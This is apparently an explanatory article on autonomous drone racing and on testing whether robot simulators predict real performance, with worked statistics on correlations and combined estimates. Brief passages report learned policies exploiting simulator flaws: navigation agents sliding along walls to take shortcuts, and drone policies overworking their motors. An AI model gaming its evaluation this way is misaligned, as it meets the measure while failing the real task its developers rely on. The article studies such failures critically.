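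Without motion capture, the team needed another way to calibrate the camera, whose angle shifted whenever the drone crashed. They used the known size and shape of the gates, along with their estimates of the drone's position and camera angle, to calculate where each gate should appear in a recorded image. They then adjusted the estimated angle to increase the overlap with where the gate actually appeared. In one test on real flight data, the overlap rose from 0.64 to 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match. After a crash, they flew one of their safer policies around the track and recalibrated from that flight.

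In the knockout against humans, MonoRace raced three world champions, one in each heat. It flew two laps in 17.18 and 16.59 seconds in the first two heats, while the two drones in the runner-up heat took 19.14 and 19.71. The official results list no finishing time for any of its three opponents, or for MonoRace in the final. MonoRace was clearly fast, but all three wins came against pilots who didn't finish. Three wins in three heats also give a lower bound of only 0.37 on its chance of winning a heat.

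Bahnam and colleagues compared several of their policies in the simulator and on the real track. The average simulated times were close to the real ones, so the simulator could support claims about how fast the drones would fly in reality. The simulated crash rates were less accurate and couldn't support claims about how often the drones would crash. Training assumed that the drone always knew its exact position, and the simulator didn't accurately model the vision errors that caused some of the real crashes.

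Some crashes had causes that few people would have thought to simulate. In hard turns, thrust and vibration pushed the accelerometer past its limit of 16 g, and its wrong readings ruined the position estimate. The policy that won the time trial between machines crashed twice in seven flights, both times for this reason. The team then replaced suspicious readings with the acceleration that their model of the drone predicted, and the next three flights succeeded. In ten other flights, electrical interference corrupted between 8 and 75 percent of the camera images, though the drone could complete the course with half of them corrupted.

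At the next championship, in January 2026, the South Korean pilot Minchan Kim beat an autonomous drone from TII Racing, a team from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, by five heats to four. The rules again allowed only one camera and an inertial sensor, according to DroneDJ (2026). Khaleej Times' *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* reports that Kim often let the drone lead and flew clean laps until it made a mistake. In the last heat it clipped a gate and could not recover. Aaesha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the team, said that Kim had been able to recover from a fall, and that unfamiliar lighting or another drone nearby could make the team's drone lose control.

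This was a different drone from MonoRace, so the result doesn't reverse the 2025 one. But nine heats against one pilot are better evidence of reliability than one heat against each of three, and they suggest that the two sides were close. *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* (DeGeurin, 2026) was published in October 2026, but it reports MonoRace's 2025 victory, not a rematch.

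Another competition, the AI Grand Prix, could provide more direct evidence about simulators. The Drone Champions League planned it as a series in which teams qualify in a virtual environment, adapt their software to real drones, and then race in Ohio in November 2026. Comparing the virtual and real rankings would show how well performance in the simulator predicted performance in the real race, at least among the teams that qualified.

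### From camera images to motor commands

MonoRace relies on rectangular gates of known size, so its positioning software would be of little use in a forest. End-to-end systems aim to avoid such specialised parts by learning to go directly from images to actions. *SkyDreamer* (Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues, 2025) lists four earlier end-to-end systems for drone racing, all of which did some of their computing off the drone. Three of them replaced the real camera's images in flight with images that a computer drew from the drone's position, as measured by motion capture.

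SkyDreamer runs entirely on the same type of drone that raced in Abu Dhabi in 2025. Its developers train a world model on simulated flights, then train the policy on short sequences that the world model predicts. The world model also learns to estimate quantities that are available directly only in simulation, such as the drone's position, its camera angle and the top speed of its motors, so it can infer them in flight from the drone's recent behaviour. During one real flight, a weak battery cut the motors' top speed by about 30 percent, below any value used in training. SkyDreamer detected the drop, changed its path and finished all five laps.

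SkyDreamer is "end-to-end" only in a qualified sense, because a separate network first reduces each image to an outline of the gates. The developers trained that network on 200 hand-labelled real images for one type of gate and 700 for another, plus synthetic ones. They also trained another network on about 4,000 real and simulated outlines to make the simulated ones look more realistic. SkyDreamer still needs a map of the gates, and in one test the team had to cover part of the hall that looked like a gate.

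On three small tracks, SkyDreamer flew 75 laps in 15 flights without a crash, not counting one flight that the team aborted because the system didn't register passing a gate. Fifteen flights without a crash are compatible with a crash rate of up to 18 percent per flight. On a larger track, where it reached 21 metres a second, five of six flights succeeded. The failed flight used a drone whose camera angle was outside the training range. Verraest and colleagues describe SkyDreamer as "likely" to be at champion level, based on its speed and acceleration, but it hasn't raced a human.

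Their first policies also exploited the fact that the simulator didn't model motor damage. They switched the motors rapidly between full power and none, which can be the fastest way to fly in simulation but overheats or burns out real motors. The team added a penalty for abrupt changes in motor power.

### Why it worked for drones

These successes share several features that might explain them. The races are short, the physics is measurable, there are few other actors, crashes have minor consequences, and most of the developers used real data at some stage. The experiments support some of these explanations better than others.

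A 17-second flight at 500 commands a second involves more than 8,000 decisions, enough for small errors to add up to a crash. The drone probably avoids this because each gate gives it a new fix on its position, which lets it correct earlier errors. Long tasks with frequent corrections may therefore also be feasible. Mukherjee (2026), in *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans*, reports that only six of 21 robots finished a Beijing half marathon in 2025, and that a robot beat the human world record a year later. But a race result doesn't show how much of the robot's training took place in a simulator.

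An accurate physics model helps but isn't always necessary. On MonoRace's fastest lap, the measured forces sometimes differed from the simulator's basic model by more than 30 percent, and the drone still finished. Trumpp, Hoornaert and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Real-World Autonomous Racing via Attenuated Residual Policy Optimization*, transferred a policy to one-tenth-scale racing cars without fitting the simulated tyres to real ones. Real data seems to matter more for perception. Swift, MonoRace and SkyDreamer all used real images or sensor recordings to prepare their perception systems, while Song and colleagues' policy largely avoided the need for onboard perception by using motion capture.

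There is stronger evidence that these systems depend on having few other actors. Collisions with the opponent accounted for four of Swift's ten losses. MonoRace won when racing alone and against humans, but came third when four autonomous drones flew together, because it couldn't detect the others and flew into one. In a similar four-drone race in January 2026, only one drone finished.

Because drones are cheap to crash, developers can find problems they hadn't simulated. The MonoRace team could crash, repair the drone, recalibrate the camera and fly again during the competition. Developers couldn't do this with a fighter jet. The team could also race their fastest policy against humans, which took about 16 seconds, instead of one that took about 23 seconds but had succeeded in 88 percent of 43 flights. Full-size racing cars are far more expensive to crash, and Maher (2026), in *AI is getting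 frighteningly close to matching F1 drivers around a circuit*, puts autonomous ones a few seconds behind human drivers. The cost of crashes may be one reason, but cars also differ from drones in their tyres, sensors and tracks, so the comparison can't show how much that cost matters.

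## Testing whether simulated scores predict real ones

The MonoRace team flew the same policies in its simulator and on the track, and found that the simulator forecast lap times well but crash rates badly. Researchers who work with robot arms now use this kind of comparison as a standard test of a simulator's predictivity, which is how well its scores forecast real ones. They have a strong motive, since real trials are slow and someone has to reset the objects after each attempt. Many of the correlations they publish are above 0.9. Most of these figures are weaker evidence than they look, but they support some practical uses.

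### How to run the comparison

1. Choose several policies that differ in quality. They should resemble the policies that the simulator will later have to judge, and some should be close to the best available.
2. Fix the simulator, the policies and the definition of success before seeing any results.
3. Choose a set of starting conditions and reproduce them in the simulator and in reality.
4. Run every policy from every starting condition in both places, with the same time limit. Each matching pair of runs is a paired trial.
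5. Compare the simulated and real success rates, both in order and in level, and work out the uncertainty.
6. Repeat the comparison on tasks or scenes that nobody used to tune the simulator.

To match the starting conditions, Zhang and colleagues, who tested policies on a rope, a soft toy and a T-shaped block, laid out a grid of positions and angles in the simulator. They then overlaid each simulated scene on the live camera picture so that a person could put the real object in the same place. The *SimFoundry* team matched only the range of positions, partly so that its results wouldn't depend on particular robot poses. Exact matching removes more chance variation, which also helps developers who use paired trials to estimate real performance more precisely.

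Simulated and real tests can define success differently without anyone noticing. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, people judged the real attempts, while a program judged the simulated ones from the exact positions of the objects. Scores also depend on when success is checked. In *MolmoSpaces*, a large collection of simulated homes and other interiors, Kim, Pumacay and colleagues (2026) found that some policies complete a task and then undo it before time runs out. A simulator that stops at the first success will give such a policy a higher score than a tester who looks at the table at the end would.

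### Four measures and a worked example

Let xᵢ be the real success rate of policy i, yᵢ its simulated success rate, and N the number of policies. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the pairs of rates follow a straight line:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²],

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. It is 1 for a perfect rising line and 0 if there is no linear relationship.

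The Spearman rank correlation applies the same formula to the policies' ranks. If there are no ties, it equals

1 − 6Σdᵢ² / [N(N² − 1)],

where dᵢ is the difference between policy i's real and simulated ranks.

The MMRV is the average of one value per policy. That value is the largest difference in real score between the policy and any other that the simulator misorders it against, or zero if there are none. The mean bias is the average sim-to-real gap, yᵢ − xᵢ.

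Here is an invented example with four policies.

| Policy | Reality | Simulator | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 70% | −10 |
| B | 60% | 50% | −10 |
| C | 55% | 58% | +3 |
| D | 20% | 10% | −10 |

1. The average rates are 53.75 percent in reality and 47 percent in the simulator, so the mean bias is about −7 points.
2. The products of the deviations add up to 1,885, and the squared deviations to 1,868.75 and 2,028. So r = 1,885 / √(1,868.75 × 2,028), or about 0.97.
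3. Only B and C swap places, and each moves by one rank. Spearman is 1 − (6 × 2)/(4 × 15) = 0.8.
4. B and C differ by 5 points in reality. The MMRV is (0 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0)/4 = 0.025.

These are good scores. The top policy in simulation is also the best real one, and a developer choosing between B and C would lose only 5 points by following the simulator. The simulator underestimates three of the policies by exactly 10 points but overestimates C by 3, so C is the policy to investigate, which the mean bias alone would not show.

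The uncertainty is very large. The Fisher transformation converts r to

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)],

which has a standard error of about 1/√(N − 3). In the example, z is about 2.06 and the standard error is 1, so the 95 percent interval for z runs from about 0.10 to 4.02. Converted back, the interval for r runs from about 0.1 to 0.999. The method is only approximate for so few policies, but an r of 0.97 from four policies is clearly compatible with a simulator that predicts very little. With three policies the formula divides by zero. Running more trials of each policy makes the individual success rates more precise, but N counts policies, so it doesn't solve this problem.

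Pearson, Spearman and MMRV also do not measure bias. If the simulator in the example had halved all its scores, to 35, 25, 29 and 5 percent, all three would have stayed the same while the mean bias grew to −30 points. Anyone making a claim about the level of real-world performance therefore needs to know the bias as well as the correlation.

### The first studies: navigation and manipulation

*Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2020) tested nine navigation agents both on a real wheeled robot in a laboratory and in a replica of that laboratory, built from a 3D scan in the Habitat simulator. With the settings from a 2019 navigation competition, the correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18, so a higher ranking in that competition gave little reason to expect better performance on a real robot.

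The main cause was that simulated agents slid along walls they hit instead of stopping. The agents had learned to exploit this by taking shortcuts through places where a real robot would get stuck. Kadian and colleagues then changed the simulator's settings, and the correlation rose to 0.84. With nine agents, the 95 percent interval for that figure runs from about 0.41 to 0.97. The figure may also be somewhat too high, because they tuned the settings using real results from the same room and the same agents.

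Li, Hsu and colleagues applied the method to robot arms in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024), which introduced a set of simulated test scenes called SIMPLER. The policies had been trained on real demonstrations, so they couldn't have learned to exploit the simulator. The researchers tried to reduce only the two differences between simulation and reality that they thought mattered most: how the arm follows commands and how the scene looks. To match the scene's appearance, they placed simulated objects in front of a photograph of the real background. They reported strong correlations between simulated and real performance, and also introduced the MMRV.

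A photograph works only if the camera stays still. Many newer robots also have a camera on the wrist, so Zhang and colleagues used scans that a computer can redraw from any angle. More recent work has tested SIMPLER against other simulators on new tasks, with less encouraging results.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies mostly test general-purpose policies, which take camera images and a written instruction and output arm movements. *DREAM* (Sato, Matsushima and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed a tabletop from a short video and compared three policies in the reconstruction and on the real arm. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used a learned world model instead of a conventional simulator. Neither Jeon and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues ran new real trials for their comparisons. Both groups relied mainly on RoboArena, a public set of real-world results from many locations,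 all obtained with a standard one-armed set-up called DROID.

| Study | Policies and tasks | Real trials | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Saved versions of 4 policy types, 3 tasks | 16–27 per version | 0.90–0.94 |
| Sato and colleagues | 3 policies, 2 tasks | 15 per policy and task | 0.98 and 0.99 |
| *SimFoundry* | 3–5 policies on each of 7 tasks | 25 per policy and task | 0.81–0.995, mean 0.91 |
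| Kim and colleagues | General-purpose and specialised policies, picking up objects | 752 existing results | 0.96 |
| Jeon and colleagues | 8 policies, many tasks | Existing leaderboard | 0.99 |

Sato and colleagues' reconstruction ranked the three policies correctly on both tasks, giving an MMRV of zero. A random ordering of three policies would be correct one time in six, so chance alone would get both tasks right about one time in 36. This is moderately good evidence that the simulator can rank policies. The correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 add little, because three points often lie close to a line.

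Kim and colleagues obtained their result using simulated rooms that were not copies of the rooms used in the real trials. Apparently, a simulator does not have to match each real scene to rank policies by how well they pick up objects, at least when the results cover many scenes. They had fewer real episodes of opening and closing drawers and cupboards, and the correlations for those tasks were positive but much less certain.

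The simulated comparison also depended on the wording of the instructions. π0 and π0.5 are two generations of a policy from the company Physical Intelligence. In the simulator, π0 came within 1 point of π0.5 when instructions used the phrasing most common in the DROID training data, but was 14 points behind with other phrasings. An assessor comparing two policies should therefore simulate them with the instructions people will actually give the robot.

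*SimFoundry* also compared its scenes with scenes built in PolaRiS, an earlier system for reconstructing real workspaces. The mean correlation was 0.91 for SimFoundry and about 0.31 for PolaRiS, which gave most policies very low scores. On one task, throwing away trash, all three policies scored zero in PolaRiS, so the correlation was undefined. The MMRV was still 0.253, because its formula records a ranking error for the worse policy when two policies tie in simulation but their real rates differ.

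The comparison probably favours SimFoundry. Its developers built the PolaRiS scenes themselves and skipped the brief training on simulated images that PolaRiS recommends before testing. They also adjusted object positions by hand in the SimFoundry scenes.

### A learned world model as the test instrument

A learned world model is attractive for testing in many different places because it needs only a starting image, whereas conventional simulators need someone to model each object and scene. Jeon and colleagues trained a world model on recordings from DROID robots. To test a policy, they gave the world model the first camera images from a real RoboArena episode. The policy chose an action, the world model generated the next images, and the cycle repeated for 30 seconds. They did this for eight policies and produced 4,186 videos, using about 100 hours of computing on a high-end graphics processor.

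Jeon and colleagues had GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model, watch each generated video and score the policy's progress from 0 to 5, because the video contains no physical object whose final position a program could check. Scoring progress also helped when the world model made an object vanish from the images, which is a known weakness of such models. A yes-or-no judgement would count that error as the policy's failure, whereas a progress score can give credit for what the policy did before it. GPT-4o looked for such errors in the wrist camera's view and assessed progress from the two fixed cameras.

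The correlation with the real leaderboard was 0.989, and the Spearman rank correlation was 0.970. With eight policies, the Fisher interval for the first figure is about 0.94 to 0.998, so this is much stronger evidence than a similar correlation from three or four policies. The correlation was lower when the team used fewer trials, which suggests that errors in individual videos partly cancel out over thousands of them. The result therefore supports using the world model to rank policies over a broad mix of tasks, but it gives much weaker support for trusting one video or a small set of videos of one task. The training recordings and the real tests also came from the same type of robot, so results might be worse with a different arm or camera position.

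### One policy on many tasks

Some correlations cited in the same discussions compare tasks rather than policies. X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) gives a linear correlation of 0.84 between simulated and real progress scores for one policy on eight tasks. This shows how well the simulator identified the tasks that were hard for that policy, but not whether it can pick the better of two policies. For complete success the correlation was 0.74, and with only eight tasks its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.95.

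The report's more useful finding is that the policy grasped much better on the real robot than in simulation, even though its success rates were similar. It put a spoon in a bowl in 100 percent of real attempts and 80 percent of simulated ones. On the real robot, it picked up the spoon at the first try. In nearly every simulated attempt it had to try repeatedly, and in the example that X Square Robot describes it needed ten tries.

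That difference mattered when the policy had to place a pair of glasses on a shelf, which it did in 70 percent of real trials and in none of the simulated ones. After a failed placement, the legs of the simulated glasses could fold, leaving the policy in a situation it had never seen, so it couldn't make up for the simulator's errors by trying again as it could with the spoon. An assessor should watch some of the paired trials, or at least compare how long they took and how many attempts the robot needed.

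### Why a high correlation can mislead

A wide range of quality makes a correlation look better. Suppose a simulated rate equals the real rate plus a constant and an independent error that has a standard deviation of e points. If the real rates have a standard deviation of s points, the correlation is

r = s / √(s² + e²).

For a simulator with e = 10, r is 0.95 if the policies range from hopeless to excellent (say, s = 30), but only 0.45 if they are all similar (s = 5). Developers spend most of their effort choosing between similar policies, so the lower value is often the relevant one.

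*SimFoundry* reports its highest correlation between simulated and real success rates, 0.995, on a task of putting a marker in a cup. Two policies succeeded in 28 and 40 percent of real trials, and the other three in 88, 88 and 92 percent. The simulator separated these two groups perfectly. Among the top three policies, the correlation is only 0.5, and even that means little because each policy had 25 trials, so a single trial changes its success rate by 4 percentage points. On another task, putting a cup in a bowl, three policies tied at 92 percent in the simulator, while their real rates were 92, 100 and 100 percent. Those differences are also small enough to be chance. The data can't show whether the simulator would rank the best policies correctly, and harder tasks would be needed to find out.

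With few real trials, chance can also make a simulator look worse than it is. If a policy succeeds half the time, its measured success rate over 25 real trials has a standard error of 10 percentage points, so even a perfect simulator would not reach a correlation of 1 with the measured rates.

Most of the simulators had an advantage because their developers had built them for the test scenes. Zhang and colleagues scanned each object, Sato and colleagues scanned the tabletop, and X Square Robot matched the lights and objects by hand. The results don't show that a simulator would predict real scores as well in a new scene without this work.

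*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* is a tougher test because it evaluates other people's simulators and has no system of its own to promote. The study ran five policies on nine tasks while changing the scene's appearance, its layout, the instruction or the objects, for a total of 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real attempts.

| Simulator | Mean Spearman | Mean Pearson | Mean MMRV |
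|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.128 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.575 | 0.725 | 0.060 |
| REALM | 0.70 | 0.785 | 0.030 |

These correlations are well below those in most developers' own studies. They also varied a lot within one simulator, which a single overall correlation can hide. VLA-Arena's ranking of the five policies matched the real one exactly when the instructions changed (Spearman 1), but was unrelated to it when the scene's appearance changed (Spearman 0).

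The differences between the simulators are less certain than they look in the table. A random ordering of five policies reaches a Spearman correlation of 0.7 or more about 12 percent of the time. Each real ranking was also based on about 45 attempts per policy, which leaves an error of about 7 points in each success rate. A developer who only wanted the best policy would have done equally well with REALM or VLA-Arena, because both ranked π0.5 first under all four kinds of change, which was correct for three.

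Briefly training the policies further in REALM raised its mean Spearman correlation from 0.70 to 0.875, presumably because the policies adapted to the simulator's images. This seems reasonable, but the adapted policy is not quite the policy that will control the real robot, and the study warns that too much of this training can hide how well a policy generalises.

### Policies that learned in the simulator

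Nearly all the high correlations come from policies that learned from real data. Kadian and colleagues' sliding agents give reason to expect lower correlations for policies trained in the simulator, and *SimFoundry* reports a recent case. It trained versions of π0.5 on different data to open a drawer, put a marker inside and close it, then tested each version in the simulator and on the robot.

| Training data for the task | Success in simulator | Success on robot |
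|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 60% | 20% |
| Real | 20% | 60% |
| Both | 60% | 92% |

The simulator ranked the first two in the wrong order, since each did best in the environment it had learned in. It also rated the first and third as equal, although they differed by 72 points in reality. On this task, the correlation was 0.915 across three policies with real training data, but only about 0.31 across all six versions of π0 and π0.5 in the experiment, including those with simulated training data.

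For one task on a two-armed robot, simulated scores gave no indication of which policies would work better in reality. Four policies for throwing away trash, which differed in the variety of simulated objects they had trained on, succeeded in 97 or 98 percent of simulated attempts. Their real success rates were 0, 9, 45 and 28 percent. More variety in training improved real performance, at least up to a point.

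A developer who wants to compare policies with different training histories should therefore include the same mixture in the validation.

### Choosing policies and predicting success rates

The evidence supports using a validated simulator to discard clearly inferior policies and to choose among saved versions of the same policy, known as checkpoints. Training for longer doesn't always improve a policy, so developers have to decide which checkpoint to keep. In one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a policy for packing the soft toy was best after 5,000 training steps and much worse after 7,000, both in the simulator and in reality. For some policies, the simulated success rates were inaccurate but still rose and fell with the real ones. Simulators are well suited to comparing checkpoints because checkpoints share a design and training data, so the simulator's errors should affect them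 similarly.

The more the gap between simulated and real scores varies between policies, the larger a simulated lead must be to predict a real one. In Sato and colleagues' tests, simulated success was 7 to 14 points too low, except for one weak policy with no gap. Any policy that led another by more than 14 points in simulation would also have led it in reality. On *SimFoundry*'s cup-and-bowl task, the gaps ranged from −32 points to 0, so the simulator could have reversed the order of two policies whose real scores differed by nearly 32 points. Developers can easily calculate the spread of the gaps from paired results, and it is more informative than the correlation for a particular decision.

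Simulation can predict absolute success rates poorly even when its scores correlate well with real ones. *SimFoundry*'s mean bias was −47 points for stacking dishware, −39 for storing a marker and +8 for clearing a table, although the correlation was above 0.8 on all three tasks. Using the bias from stacking dishware to correct the forecast for clearing a table would make that forecast far worse. A correction might work for new policies of the same kind on the same task, but the developer would need real trials of that task to calculate it.

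Some methods that improve the ranking also change what the simulated score measures. *SimFoundry* raised its mean correlation on three multi-step tasks from 0.90 to 0.95 by starting the simulated robot partway through, for example with the drawer already open. This kept a difficult first step from hiding differences in the later ones. But the real robot still had to do the whole task, so the simulated and real rates no longer measured the same thing, and the bias on the marker-storing task went from −39 points to +8.

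Simulated scores are least certain to predict real ones in new settings. X Square Robot's strongest policy succeeded in 54 percent of simulated attempts under conditions like those in its training, and in 34 percent when the developers changed features such as the objects, lighting and layout. On one task, putting a cup on a plate, its success rate fell from 90 percent to zero. Even if a simulator had matched reality perfectly under the familiar conditions, the developers could not have used it to foresee that drop without also making the changes in the simulator. They would still need real trials under the new conditions to check whether the simulated drop was the right size.

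## Combining many simulated trials with a few real ones

Some of the simulators in the robot-arm studies underestimated real success by 40 points or more. Such a simulator can't replace real trials, but it can make an estimate from them more precise without biasing it. Its scores can be wrong on average, as long as they show which individual trials are hard.

### Real trials alone

Suppose testers fly a drone at a gate n times, from starting conditions picked at random from those it will meet in use, and it passes a share p of the time. The standard error of p is

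√[p(1 − p)/n],

and the usual 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. If the drone passes about half the time, 20 flights leave an uncertainty of ±22 points. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands, puts the price of ±10 points at about 100 real trials, and ±5 would take about 400. Most robotics studies run only 20 to 40, according to *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*.

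Some of this uncertainty comes from random variation in the starting conditions. In 20 flights, the drone may get mostly easy conditions, and the pass rate alone would not show this.

### Correcting for an easy draw

Testers can check whether their real flights happened to start from easy conditions by repeating those flights in a simulator. Suppose a drone passes 80 of 100 real gates. In simulation, it passes 60 percent from the same 100 starting conditions but only 55 percent from 100,000 random ones. The real starting conditions were apparently easy enough to raise the pass rate by 5 points, so the testers lower their estimate from 80 to 75 percent. The simulator is about 20 points too pessimistic, but that error is in both simulated averages and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

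Statisticians call this the method of control variates. In general,

estimate = (real average) − β × (simulated average of the paired trials − simulated average of many trials),

where the weight β sets how much of the correction to apply. In the example it is 1. Both simulated averages estimate the same quantity, so the correction is zero on average, and the estimate is unbiased for any β that the testers fix in advance.

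Let Y be the real outcome of a trial and S its simulated outcome. The best weight follows in three steps:

1. With unlimited simulated trials, the last average has no error, and the variance of the estimate is [Var(Y) − 2β·Cov(Y, S) + β²·Var(S)]/n.
2. This is smallest at β = Cov(Y, S)/Var(S).
3. Substituting that value gives (1 − ρ²)·Var(Y)/n, where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated outcomes, trial by trial.

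An estimate from n real trials alone has a variance of Var(Y)/n, so n paired trials give the same precision as n/(1 − ρ²) unpaired real ones. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that with only k extra simulated trials, ρ² in this formula is replaced by the smaller ρ²·k/(k + n). The table applies both formulas to 100 real trials.

| ρ | Worth with unlimited simulated trials | Worth with 1,000 simulated trials |
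|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 110 | 109 |
| 0.5 | 133 | 129 |
| 0.7 | 196 | 180 |
| 0.9 | 526 | 379 |

A moderate correlation between simulated and real results helps little. Even at a correlation of 0.7, adding simulated trials has the same effect as doubling the number of real ones, which narrows the confidence interval by less than a third.

### Why a simulator that ranks policies well may not help

The correlation across policies, which simulator papers usually report, can be close to 1 even when ρ is zero.

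Three hypothetical policies succeed 20, 50 and 80 percent of the time, both in reality and in the simulator, so the correlation across policies is exactly 1. The middle policy's real and simulated outcomes can then be compared in 100 paired trials for each of two possible simulators.

| Outcome | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|
| Success in both | 25 | 45 |
| Success only in reality | 25 | 5 |
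| Success only in the simulator | 25 | 5 |
| Failure in both | 25 | 45 |

Both simulators match the real success rate. With simulator A, the chance of a real success is still 50 percent after a simulated one, so ρ is 0 and the simulator can't correct for a sample of real trials that happens to be easy. With simulator B, ρ is 0.8, and 100 real trials give as precise an estimate as 278 would without the simulator. A developer therefore can't use the correlation of 0.989 that Jeon and colleagues found across eight policies to work out how many real trials their world model could save.

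In *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) found that an automatic score for question-answering software tracked human judgements well when comparing whole systems, but the correlation was only 0.31 for individual answers from one system. Across their question-answering and summarising tasks, combining automatic scores with human judgements cut costs by only 7 to 13 percent.

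Chaganty and colleagues also point out that better automatic scores can help only so much, because people disagreed about the same answer and no score can predict that noise. Similarly, a robot arm may succeed once and fail the next time from what looks like the same position. If half the variance in real outcomes is luck of this sort, ρ can't exceed about 0.71, and even the best possible simulator only makes each real trial as informative as two.

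The share of paired trials with matching outcomes can also be misleading. A policy that succeeds 94 percent of the time in both simulation and reality would match in 89 percent of pairs even if its simulated and real failures were unrelated. *WALL-SS* (2026), which presents another learned world model, reports matching outcomes in 527 of 600 pairs, or 88 percent. Its trials covered five versions of a policy, from weak to strong, so a high success rate probably doesn't explain most of the agreement. But some of the agreement must come from differences between the versions, and that part doesn't help estimate the success rate of any one version.

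### Prediction-powered inference

The same idea works for any prediction that is easier to obtain than the measurement it stands in for. In *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed it for machine-learning predictions in fields such as astronomy and ecology, and extended it from averages to quantities such as quantiles and regression coefficients. Their method does not require accurate predictions, although better ones give narrower intervals. For averages, it amounts to the formula above with β = 1, so the estimate is the average prediction over many cases plus the average error (measurement minus prediction) in the few measured cases.

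With β fixed at 1, the variance is Var(Y − S)/n, so adding simulated trials reduces the variance only if Var(Y − S) is below Var(Y). When real and simulated outcomes have equal variance, that requires ρ above 0.5. A later version, PPI++, estimates the best β from the data. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *No Free Lunch* that survey statisticians had used equivalent formulas for decades.

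### How many real trials it has saved

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* applies prediction-powered inference to a robot arm, in a method called SureSim. The arm picked up objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and put them on a plate or in a box, with partial credit for a grasp. The researchers had about 120 real objects and generated a 3D model of each from a single photograph. Each estimate combined 60 paired trials with 700 to 2,100 additional simulated ones. To raise ρ, they used the same random seeds in the real and simulated trials and averaged the results from 20 slightly shifted simulated starts for each real one.

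Luo, Yang and colleagues used control variates on a self-driving car and a four-legged robot. The table shows how many fewer real trials each test needed for the same precision.

| Test | Paired trials | ρ | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, policy trained on one object | 60 | 0.70 | Over 25% |
| Arm, π0 from four positions | 60 | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| Arm, π0 from three easier positions | 60 | −0.05 | None |
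| Car, distance to nearest vehicle at intersections | 138 | 0.995 | 83% |
| Four-legged robot, error in following commanded speed | 200 | 0.07 | Almost none |

In the first test, the variance was 0.104 for the real scores and 0.054 for the difference between real and simulated scores. On those figures, the simulator should have saved nearly half the real trials. The measured saving was smaller, probably because SureSim's intervals have a guarantee that holds for any number of trials, which makes them wider.

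The third test suggests that simulation may not help confirm that a very good policy is as good as it seems. From the easier positions, π0 scored 0.98 out of 1 on the real robot, so there was little variation to predict, and the simulator's failures didn't match the few real ones. Using the simulator would have roughly doubled the variance of the estimate.

The car result is the most impressive, since 138 paired trials gave the same precision as 807 real trials alone. However, a high ρ was likely in this test because the simulator reconstructed scenes from the car's own recordings, so both trials in each pair had the same road and traffic. The measure used, distance to the nearest vehicle, also depends heavily on the other vehicles' positions, which came from the recordings. The correlation might be lower for a measure that depends more on the car's decisions.

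For the four-legged robot, Luo and colleagues tried to strengthen the weak correlation by training a small model to predict the real error from the simulated error and the commanded speed. Training on 50 of the 200 pairs raised ρ from 0.07 to 0.62. But those 50 pairs could not then be used for the estimate itself, and the variance fell by only about 6 percent.

None of these real-world tests had enough trials to show whether the combined estimates were closer to the truth. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (*Beyond Binary Success*, 2026) checked this by running 300 real trials of each of two policies for grasping an E-shaped block. They then made three estimates for each policy, each from 20 new paired trials and the same 1,000 simulated ones.

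| Set of 20 pairs | π0.5, real only | π0.5, combined | π0, real only | π0, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75% | 70% | 65% | 57% |
| Second | 55% | 66% | 65% | 57% |
| Third | 75% | 71% | 55% | 62% |
| 300 real trials | 65% | | 60% | |

The combined estimate was closer than the real-only estimate to the 300-trial figure in all six cases, and the largest error fell from 10 points to 6. The standard deviation of the three π0.5 estimates also fell, from 11.5 to 2.6 points, but three estimates are too few to measure a standard deviation reliably. With 20 real trials, chance alone should produce a standard deviation of about 11 points for either policy, but the real-only estimates for π0 had a standard deviation of only 5.8.

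Developers may save as many real trials by scoring each one more finely. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a method for comparing policies that scores progress instead of just success and stops testing once the result is clear. The method cut real trials by about 45 percent. In one case, it took 18 trials to establish a difference that would have taken 80 with pass-or-fail scores. But a robot that nearly always gets halfway may never finish the job, so progress scores alone don't show how often it succeeds.

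### The danger of very small samples

In theory, the best weight can never make an estimate worse, because a useless simulator gets a weight of zero. In practice, testers have to estimate the weight from the same few real trials. Mani and colleagues calculated what this costs. For normally distributed outcomes, PPI++ beats real trials alone only if the size of ρ exceeds

1/√(n − 2),

which is 0.24 for 20 real trials and 0.10 for 102.

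A bigger problem is that the standard formula always gives a narrower interval than real trials alone would, even when the estimate is less precise. In one test on protein data with 20 measured cases, the intervals contained the true value only 87 percent of the time, less often than ordinary intervals did. Splitting the data, so that one half sets the weight for the other, fixes most of this problem but raises the required ρ to 0.35 for 20 trials.

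*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) describes a method that uses neither the weight nor the pairs. For each candidate success rate m, an imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets against m. Each real trial multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + λ(y − m), where y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and λ is a stake chosen before the trial. If m is the true rate, the bets are fair, and the money has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units. Testers can therefore rule out any m for which the money reaches 20 units.

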